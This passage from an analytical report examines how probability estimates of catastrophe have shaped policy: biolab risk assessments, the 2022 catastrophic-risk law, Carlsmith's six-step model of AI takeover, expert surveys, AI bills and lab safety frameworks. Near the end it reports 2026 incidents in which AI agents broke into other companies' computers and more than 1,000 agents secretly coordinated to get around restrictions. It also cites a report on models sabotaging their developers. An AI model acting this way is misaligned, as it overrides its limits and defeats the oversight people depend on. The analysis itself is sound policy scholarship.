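The 2012 reviewers also thought the assessment had overstated the earthquake risk, because it put the hazard too high by a factor of perhaps 20 and ignored the strength of the building. So most of the 0.11 per cent came from an earthquake risk that was too high, and the part due to human error was too low. The reviewers concluded that the assessment was an "insufficient basis" for judging the risks, but added that a poor assessment did not imply a poor design.

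On the day of the review, Kansas's governor and its two senators issued a joint statement supporting the laboratory (Agri-Pulse 2012, *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility*). Construction of the main laboratory began in 2015, and the building opened in 2023. Congress had required an assessment and a review but had never set a maximum acceptable risk, so a critical review did not stop the project.

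### Pressure on the people who calculate

The Kansas case is the clearest example so far of an estimate that delayed a project, and it also shows the pressure on an estimate once money depends on it. DHS wanted the building, paid for the calculation and could not begin construction until it had delivered one. Because Congress had named no acceptable level of risk, a lower figure was always safer for the department. There is no evidence that anyone falsified an input, and the overstated earthquake risk counts against a deliberate effort to push every number down. But an analyst choosing among uncertain values can bias the result without cheating, by ending the search once the answer seems reasonable to the client.

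Fouchier also had a conflict of interest, since he was estimating the danger of his own research. He disclosed his funding and a related patent. His critics were not neutral either, because they were publicly arguing for the funding pause. AI developers have the same conflict as Fouchier when they estimate the dangers of their own models.

Outside review is the usual remedy, and it partly worked in Kansas. The National Research Council found the missing 50-year total in 2010 and the optimistic error rates in 2012. But it could only judge the department's work, so after two assessments and two reviews Congress still had no estimate that independent experts would defend. Under the 2026 research policy, scientists and their own institution similarly write the risk-benefit assessment, and the independent body bases its recommendation on it. The policy's penalties for false declarations may deter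 lying but will do little to prevent optimistic choices of error rate.

The estimates by Lipsitch and Inglesby and by Fouchier influenced the debate over how to assess this research, and advocates on each side cited them to support their positions on resuming it. Gryphon's assessment influenced the thinking behind the advisory board's 2016 recommendations. No probability had a visible direct effect on the US rules of 2017, 2024 or 2026. In the Kansas case, the 70 per cent figure probably contributed directly to the 2011 decision to withhold construction money again, along with the reviewers' other criticisms. The 0.11 per cent figure met a condition for releasing the money, but Congress had not made the release depend on the figure's size, and supporters of the laboratory cited it to support their case.

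## The US law that orders estimates of global catastrophic risk

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence act. The law orders an assessment of events that could cause human extinction or seriously set back civilization worldwide, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. No money depended on the result, unlike in the Kansas case, where Congress held back construction money until it had a risk assessment of one building.

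### What the Act requires

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the assessment. The U.S. Code lists the officials they must work with, including the president's national security adviser and the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation. The first report was due to four congressional committees by 23 December 2023, and a new one is due every ten years after that.

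Each report must include separate expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of the total risk over the next 30 years. The U.S. Code also requires estimates for the most worrying individual threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible". This qualification does not apply to the total, although the total is harder to estimate. The report must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years and explain what limits the department's ability to assess it.

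The law also requires FEMA and its partners to add an annex to each of the government's interagency operational plans, with a strategy for keeping Americans fed, healthy and safe after a catastrophe. FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. The department must also send Congress recommendations on preparedness and on any new powers that agencies need.

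Congress set no deadline for the annex, so the deadlines for the exercise and the later report do not start running until FEMA writes the annex. The strategy also does not depend on the estimates. Whatever the estimated risk, planners must assume that a catastrophe has destroyed several levels of critical infrastructure, left state and local governments largely unable to function, and struck when the military cannot do much to help.

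### RAND's assessment

The department and FEMA turned to a research centre that RAND operates for them. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the unclassified literature on six hazards. It came out around the end of October 2024, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), about ten months after the statutory deadline. RAND described the work as input to FEMA's response, and the report's findings do not necessarily represent the department's official view.

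The table gives the likelihoods from RAND's summary. The last column converts them to the Act's 30-year period, assuming constant rates.

| Hazard | Likelihood in RAND's summary | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | 0.2 per cent |
| Asteroid about 300 metres across | Once in about 100,000 years | 0.03 per cent |
| Asteroid about 3 kilometres across | Once in about 10 million years | 0.0003 per cent |
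| Nuclear war | Published estimates from negligible to over 80 per cent this century | From almost nothing to about 40 per cent |
| Warming above 4 degrees Celsius | Under 1 per cent | No period given |
| Severe pandemic | No number; natural pandemics becoming more likely | None |
| AI | No number; "deeply uncertain" | None |

Volcanoes and asteroids have the firmest estimates but contribute least to the total risk, together adding about a quarter of a percentage point over 30 years. Published estimates for nuclear war alone span roughly 40 percentage points. Any total would therefore depend almost entirely on judgements about nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

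RAND gave no total. Willis and colleagues concluded only that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. They gave two reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. The first was a lack of evidence: AI risk is entirely new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. They thought even structured expert elicitation would probably fall short for such risks, and they expected to have little confidence in probabilities from any source for the foreseeable future. The second reason was that the six hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed.

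They instead used storylines, which describe how each disaster could unfold, which parts of the process scientists understand, and where someone could intervene. Storylines are more useful to a planner than a percentage because they show what a stockpile or an evacuation plan would have to achieve.

The lack of evidence is a good reason to distrust a total, but a weaker reason to leave one out when Congress had asked for expert estimates and an account of their uncertainties. The second reason is an argument against ranking hazards by probability, which is a different task from adding them up. For pandemics, analysts already had usable figures, such as the 1.6 per cent annual chance of severe influenza that Fan and colleagues had calculated. RAND could have published a very wide range and explained why it was wide. The National Academies committee on nuclear risk had also chosen not to give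 a number a year earlier, but Congress had not asked it for one.

Willis and colleagues described two kinds of danger from AI. It could make existing risks worse, including those of nuclear war and pandemics. It could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might leave humans without control over their own future. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of the likelihood or consequences. Their list of possible measures includes human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to roll back a harmful system, and a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist. They listed no measures for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe because the possible pathways were too uncertain.

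Assessing the risk every ten years is often enough for supervolcanoes but not for AI, which RAND called a rapidly advancing field. The next required assessment of AI is due in December 2033.

### What had followed by late 2026

| Requirement | Deadline | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 23 December 2023 | RAND's report, autumn 2024 |
| Total risk over 30 years | Same | Not in RAND's report |
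| Annex with a strategy | None | No sign of one |
| Exercise to test the strategy | One year after the annex | No sign of one |
| Recommendations to Congress | None | No sign of any |
| Report on the strategy and exercise | One year after the exercise | No sign of one |

Web and news searches found none of the last four items. In March 2025 FEMA's planning branch named seven annexes to its response and recovery plan, on subjects such as power outages, biological incidents and space weather. The catastrophe annex was not among them, but the list may have been incomplete. The annex may also exist but be unpublished, because FEMA withholds some of its plans for security reasons. General searches cannot show whether a budget request or a report to the committees cites RAND's work, because they can easily miss a single reference in a long budget document.

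FEMA still holds national exercises, which a 2006 law requires at least every two years. *National Level Exercises* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the latest ones. The 2024 exercise simulated a hurricane in Hawaii, complicated by cyberattacks in Guam. The 2026 exercise, which began in April and is due to end in 2027, concerns terrorist cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure. This is closer to the scenario in the 2022 Act, but the stated aims are to promote good cybersecurity and coordinate the response, and nothing indicates that planners assume state governments have collapsed. The National Security Council's senior committee often guides the choice of subject. The report traces the exercises' legal basis to 1988 without mentioning the 2022 Act.

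Other decisions have moved away from the Act's aims. The strategy is supposed to promote personal and local readiness, but FEMA closed its Individual and Community Preparedness Division in September 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026) reports. A year later, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum that in effect redefined "emergency management", according to Gardner's *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA's Mission* (2026). A new administration's wish to cut costs and shift responsibility to the states explains the closure better than any view of global catastrophic risk.

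The Act did little to prevent this drift. It gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports, and it sets no penalty for an agency that never writes the annex.

### How agencies weigh rare disasters

An estimate of catastrophe could also affect a decision when agencies propose major regulations, because they must compare costs with benefits, following the White House budget office's Circular A-4. Like Fan and colleagues, they value a life saved by what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's main figure in 2021 was $11.8 million per life, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

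The same method works for rare disasters. An analyst multiplies the reduction in probability by the number of deaths and the value placed on each life, then discounts the result for delay. Agencies rarely did this for catastrophes. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, found no public regulatory assessment that tried to calculate the value of mitigating pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating a hostile AI system. Phillips-Robins proposed adding catastrophes to the circular explicitly and requiring agencies to send the White House a yearly plan with expert estimates of the risks in their field.

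The guidance has since changed twice. The 2003 version set annual discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent for future effects. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced it with a version that lowered the default rate to 2 per cent. In January 2025 President Trump directed the budget office, in Executive Order 14192, to withdraw the new version and restore the old one.

The discount rate matters more the further away a disaster is. A benefit worth $1 billion in 30 years is worth about $550 million today at 2 per cent, $410 million at 3 per cent and $130 million at 7 per cent. Restoring the 2003 rates of 3 and 7 per cent therefore weakened the case for preventing distant catastrophes, but it makes little difference for a disaster in the next few years.

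### The case for spending much more

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit rules already justify far more spending on prevention. Other advocates often appeal to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future matter a great deal. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject the sacrifices this view could demand. They count only American lives and claim that their argument holds even if future generations do not matter at all.

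They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's probabilities for the next century, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 per cent per century, or 1.85 per cent per decade.

They then consider a ten-year package of measures, such as vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of Americans, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting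 at 7 per cent.

| Inputs | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: $7 million per life, 7 per cent discount rate, risk cut by 0.1 points | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| Same as the first row, with a risk cut ten times smaller | $65 billion | $0.16 |
| Favourable: $11.8 million, 3 per cent, 0.5 points | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
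| Same, with a risk cut ten times smaller | $805 billion | $2 |

The conclusion still holds after a tenfold error with the favourable inputs, but not with the cautious ones. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points the better estimate. On the probabilities they borrowed, however, the package would have to remove more than a quarter of the decade's risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to achieve that.

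### Whether the probabilities can carry the argument

The usual objection is that nobody knows these probabilities well enough to calculate with them. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, think it misleads people to attach probabilities to pandemics, nuclear annihilation or subjection to robots. RAND's low confidence in estimates from any source supports this objection. Shulman and Thornley concede that their estimates involve difficult judgement calls, and that those for AI are the most speculative.

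Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers cannot avoid the question. Someone who claims to have no idea of the odds of a subway attack still decides whether to take the train. Similarly, a government that turns down the $400 billion package is acting as if the package would lower the risk by less than about 0.06 points, on the cautious inputs. Uncertainty is therefore no special reason to do nothing. But the reply does not show which estimate is right. Phillips-Robins recommends that agencies pair the calculation with a written justification, because tiny probabilities of enormous losses can dominate the result.

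The weakest number is the size of the risk reduction, which Shulman and Thornley support with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They say they lack the space for a full defence. Without one, the cautious version of the argument shows that the spending could be worthwhile, but readers have to judge the size of the benefit themselves.

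Their argument about ordinary pandemics is stronger. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list would be spent on countering biological threats. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures would cost. If such pandemics happen about once a century, the measures would have to prevent about one in five to achieve that reduction. The margin is small, but the once-a-century frequency is based on history, and the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, while the confirmed toll has passed 1.2 million.

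Even a sound calculation would not require anyone to fund this package, because Circular A-4 applies to regulations and most of the package is spending that Congress would have to approve. The largest cost is the Biden administration's pandemic request, which Congress did not fund.

RAND's likelihoods had no visible instrumental use in federal planning or exercises, and the strategy the Act requires would not depend on them. They may have had conceptual use inside the department that commissioned them. Pielke used the assessment symbolically, citing its view of climate change to support an argument, first made almost a decade earlier, that people give too much attention to familiar hazards. Shulman and Thornley's estimate had no instrumental use in the Biden request, because the request came first and supplied much of their cost figure.

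## Public estimates of AI takeover and the response of governments

RAND gave Congress no probability for an AI catastrophe, although several had already been published. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, made one of the most detailed estimates. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that an AI takeover would happen by 2070 and ruin humanity's long-term prospects.

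### Six steps to 5 per cent

Carlsmith's method is structured like a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment. It has six steps, and the probability of each assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same steps. Carlsmith, whose employer paid for the exercise, reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each running product in the table is the probability that every step up to that point happens.

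| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, developers can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
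| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities, so changing any one of them changes the total in the same proportion. Raising step 5 from 40 to 50 per cent lifts his total from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. Raising each of the first five steps by 10 percentage points gives a total of 12 per cent, and lowering each by 10 points gives 1.8 per cent. It is hard to imagine evidence that would show whether 40 or 50 per cent is the better figure for step 5. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the steps gave totals of about 1 and 40 per cent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

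In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 per cent, without giving new values for the steps. Faster progress in AI would not be enough to explain the change. The product would be 7.9 per cent if step 1 were certain, and only 9.9 per cent if step 2 were certain too. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later step, or about catastrophes that do not follow the six steps, for which he had originally wanted to add a point or two.

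Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps biases the estimate downwards, whichever outcome the analyst splits into steps. People rarely give a step a probability close to 100 per cent, so every extra step tends to shrink the product. They may also fail to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that Carlsmith could have asked what humanity must do to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If this requires three things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance given the others, humanity succeeds only 51 per cent of the time.

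This effect can be large. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but they answered 1 per cent when asked directly for the chance that all six steps happen. That fivefold gap is as large as the one between their direct answer and Carlsmith's 5 per cent.

The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed mainly about the last three steps. The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as he did that the first three would happen, so they were no more relaxed about the technology. For the last three combined, they gave 0.5 per cent and he gave 25 per cent. They expected people to stop a failing system long before it could take over, and many of them doubted that losing power would be an existential catastrophe at all. Carlsmith regards that last question as partly ethical. He did not move far towards their figures, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and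 he was unsure how far to trust forecasters on questions decades ahead.

### Surveys and a tournament

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey of specialists, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version of the question was about the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, so a minority gave very high figures.

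Wording had a strong effect elsewhere in the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the other half for the chance of this happening by a given year. The first group's answers put the date 17 years away, and the second group's 34 years away. When the question concerned all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined date moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Because wording can shift a date by decades, the difference between 5 and 10 per cent on a harder question means little.

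Critics have also worried that researchers who answer such surveys may be more concerned about AI than those who do not. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defended its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Selection matters in smaller samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to almost the same question, asked before a talk on the subject that the audience had chosen to attend.

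The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could bring people's estimates closer together. It ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The organisers paid specialists and superforecasters to persuade one another. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

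In a forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion. The disagreement may be too deep for argument to settle, and a follow-up study traced much of it to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. But one participant, commenting on Carlsmith's account of the superforecasters, recalled that hardly any arguing took place, at least in one subgroup, so the tournament may be weaker evidence about the limits of debate than it seems.

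*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Some of the disagreement over P(doom), slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, may therefore come from differences in familiarity with these ideas. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had read his argument and still gave a probability one fifth as high as his.

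### The newest estimates

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026 with its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years and asked for separate answers for two scenarios. In one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares the panel's answers for 2100 with older estimates.

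| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Same | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Same | 10% |

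The rows of the table describe different events, so they do not show whether experts have become more worried since 2022. The fivefold difference between the last two rows is more informative, because the same people answered both questions. An expert who overstates the danger in one scenario probably overstates it in the other, so the ratio may be accurate even if both figures are wrong. Forecasters who explained their answers mostly agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and societies less time to adapt.

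The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about whether a disaster would grow into a civilisation-wide catastrophe.

Panel results need careful reading. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, pointed out that the institute had presented one set of answers as the experts' own probability of a scenario, when the question had asked them to predict the panel's opinion. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

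The figures that politicians repeat usually come from individuals. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has spoken of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 per cent in an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Amodei's figure covers any catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including misuse by people and governments, so it is broader than Carlsmith's. Neither man published a calculation behind his figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points.

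### What legislators did with the numbers

Governments first met to discuss the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the summit, had described loss of control as an unlikely but extreme case in a speech the week before. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but gave no probability and set no binding rules. ChatGPT's success and two widely publicised open letters from that spring are enough to explain the summit. One of the letters, a single sentence with no number in it, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

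California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage from certain causes. The bill covered models based on the computing power and money spent on training them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so the veto did not rest on a low estimate of the risk.

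A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, which similarly measures the harm in numbers but describes its likelihood in words. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The US policy on dangerous pathogen research also describes the likelihood of harm in words.

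| Measure | Probability of catastrophe cited | What the rules depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | None | No binding rules |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | None | Computing power and cost of training |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | None | Computing power and developer's revenue |
| RAISE Act, signed 2025 | None | Size of the developer and its models |
| Data centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent | Type of data centre and passage of later laws |
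| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | None in the sponsors' announcement or summary | Abilities of the AI system |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None in the commitments reported | Safety teams and outside audits |

The one clear citation of such an estimate is in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. The bill's opening findings, which give the sponsors' reasons, include Hinton's figure among ten items about industry leaders and experts. Most of the others concern lost jobs. The bill would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on the approval of AI products, the sharing of economic gains, electricity bills, the climate and union jobs. If Hinton had said 1 or 2 per cent, Sanders might have left the quotation out, but the rest of the bill could have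 stayed the same.

Other bills describe the danger in words. A 2024 Senate bill begins with a finding that AI presents "a broad spectrum of risks". According to Congress Docket, an unofficial site that summarises bills, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, partly to help Congress evaluate loss of human oversight and existential threats. Unlike the 2022 law that ordered 30-year estimates of catastrophic risk, the Act would start with tests of actual systems.

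### The summer of 2026

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far more drastic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI, pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written rules, and punish individuals who broke the ban with up to 20 years in prison. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. In OpenAI's case, more than 1,000 agents had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and the company had taken nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders's office also quoted the three companies' past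 promises to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell short.

Sanders's September announcement leaves out the number he used in March, perhaps because he had an actual break-in to cite by then. A break-in is easier to explain to voters than a probability, and opponents cannot dismiss it as a guess. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he also had a political opening, since the fight over data centres had already put him on the same side as Steve Bannon, a prominent figure on the right.

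The ban would depend on what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This roughly covers the first and fifth of Carlsmith's steps. A regulator would need to judge whether a system *could* take over, but not whether it would try, which is the subject of his third and fourth steps. Two people who put the chance of takeover at 0.4 per cent and 40 per cent would have to classify the same system in the same way.

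On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments. The deadlines came later. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House said six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Such commitments do not require anyone to estimate the chance of takeover, and the companies signed the accord soon after the summer's break-ins.

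The US government had already acted once, before those incidents became public. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, the Forecasting Research Institute notes. A rule based on nationality fits a fear of foreign misuse much better than a fear of takeover, because the risk of takeover would not depend on the user's nationality.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

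The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments are right not to rely on these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there have been no AI takeovers, and they doubt that animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are similar enough to help. The second is to extrapolate using a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics and small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of large ones, but no comparable theory describes technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

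Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is little reason to trust a forecaster on rare events, because scoring hardly detects exaggeration of their probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so puts a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times too high. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better under a common scoring rule.

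The number of questions needed to compare two forecasters depends heavily on the set-up. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. Testing forecasters on rare events is therefore laborious but possible. The larger difficulty is that someone who is good at forecasting rare floods or bank failures may have no special skill at forecasting AI takeover.

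Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Their political objection is that a state owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and a number without a method behind it does not justify that. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

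Defenders of the estimates can answer that putting numbers on the risk exposes disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most on whether people could contain a failure, but without numbers they might have argued about whether AI is dangerous. Numbers also prevent misunderstandings. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would expect a techno-optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower, cite this as evidence that officials cannot interpret such estimates. But without her figure, nobody would have noticed how differently she and they use the term "techno-optimist".

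Forecasts can also be scored on questions that resolve sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with two other groups, compared a survey's predictions with what happened that year. The 2026 panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030, and that forecast can be scored too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind. Good scores would show that a forecaster understands the pace of AI and the behaviour of governments, which matter for several of Carlsmith's steps. But they would be little evidence about the chance that a failure ends in permanent disempowerment.

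A harder problem, raised by a reader of their essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that it would increase the risk, as they claim. Policies should then make sense whether the risk is high or negligible. Another reader pointed out a weakness in the forecasts. Policymakers need to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, but a single probability of doom already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. Estimates for separate scenarios, like the panel's, partly solve this problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* avoids it by examining how high a probability of catastrophe society should tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

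Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case on the level of the risk. Nobody can show that 5 per cent is a better estimate than 0.5 per cent, and a costly law that was justified at one figure but not the other would be hard to defend. The legislative record suggests, however, that governments do not yet have the problem they warn about. No enacted law in this record relied on a probability, and the sponsors of the most restrictive proposal did not use one either. Removing the numbers from the debate would not have prevented that proposal, because its supporters could point to the incidents.

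Public estimates of AI takeover had no visible instrumental use in the summit declaration, the state laws, the federal bills or the White House accord. Sanders used Hinton's figure symbolically when arguing for a moratorium on data centres. The estimates may have had conceptual use in persuading officials to treat loss of control as a policy issue, but expert warnings without numbers, and later the incidents of 2026, could explain that equally well.

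## Risk estimates in the decisions of AI laboratories

Legislators have so far written AI rules without relying on a probability of catastrophe. The companies that build the most capable models make more immediate decisions, such as whether to train a model, which safeguards to add and when to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks for these decisions. The frameworks' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, and none sets a maximum probability of harm.

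### What triggers action

A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which a developer commits to extra safeguards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the usual procedure. A company sets several thresholds, assigns safeguards to each, and tests its models to see whether they have reached one. The 2025 versions of the three frameworks worded their thresholds like this:

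| Framework | What a model must be able to do | Number for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | None |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
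| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Reach a level where, without safeguards, it "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | None |

OpenAI attached a number to the size of the harm but not to its probability, as California's SB 53 does.

These thresholds have changed decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. The company had not established that the model had reached the threshold, and it did not publish an estimate of how many attacks the protections would prevent.

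Anthropic has also published reports on the risk from its own models. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers' wishes in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible", which could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

Companies have good practical reasons to rely on capabilities, because they can test a model before release, while the harm depends on criminals, victims and defences they do not control. But a capability threshold does not show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right worry but is too vague to enforce consistently.

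### OpenAI's decisions in autumn 2026

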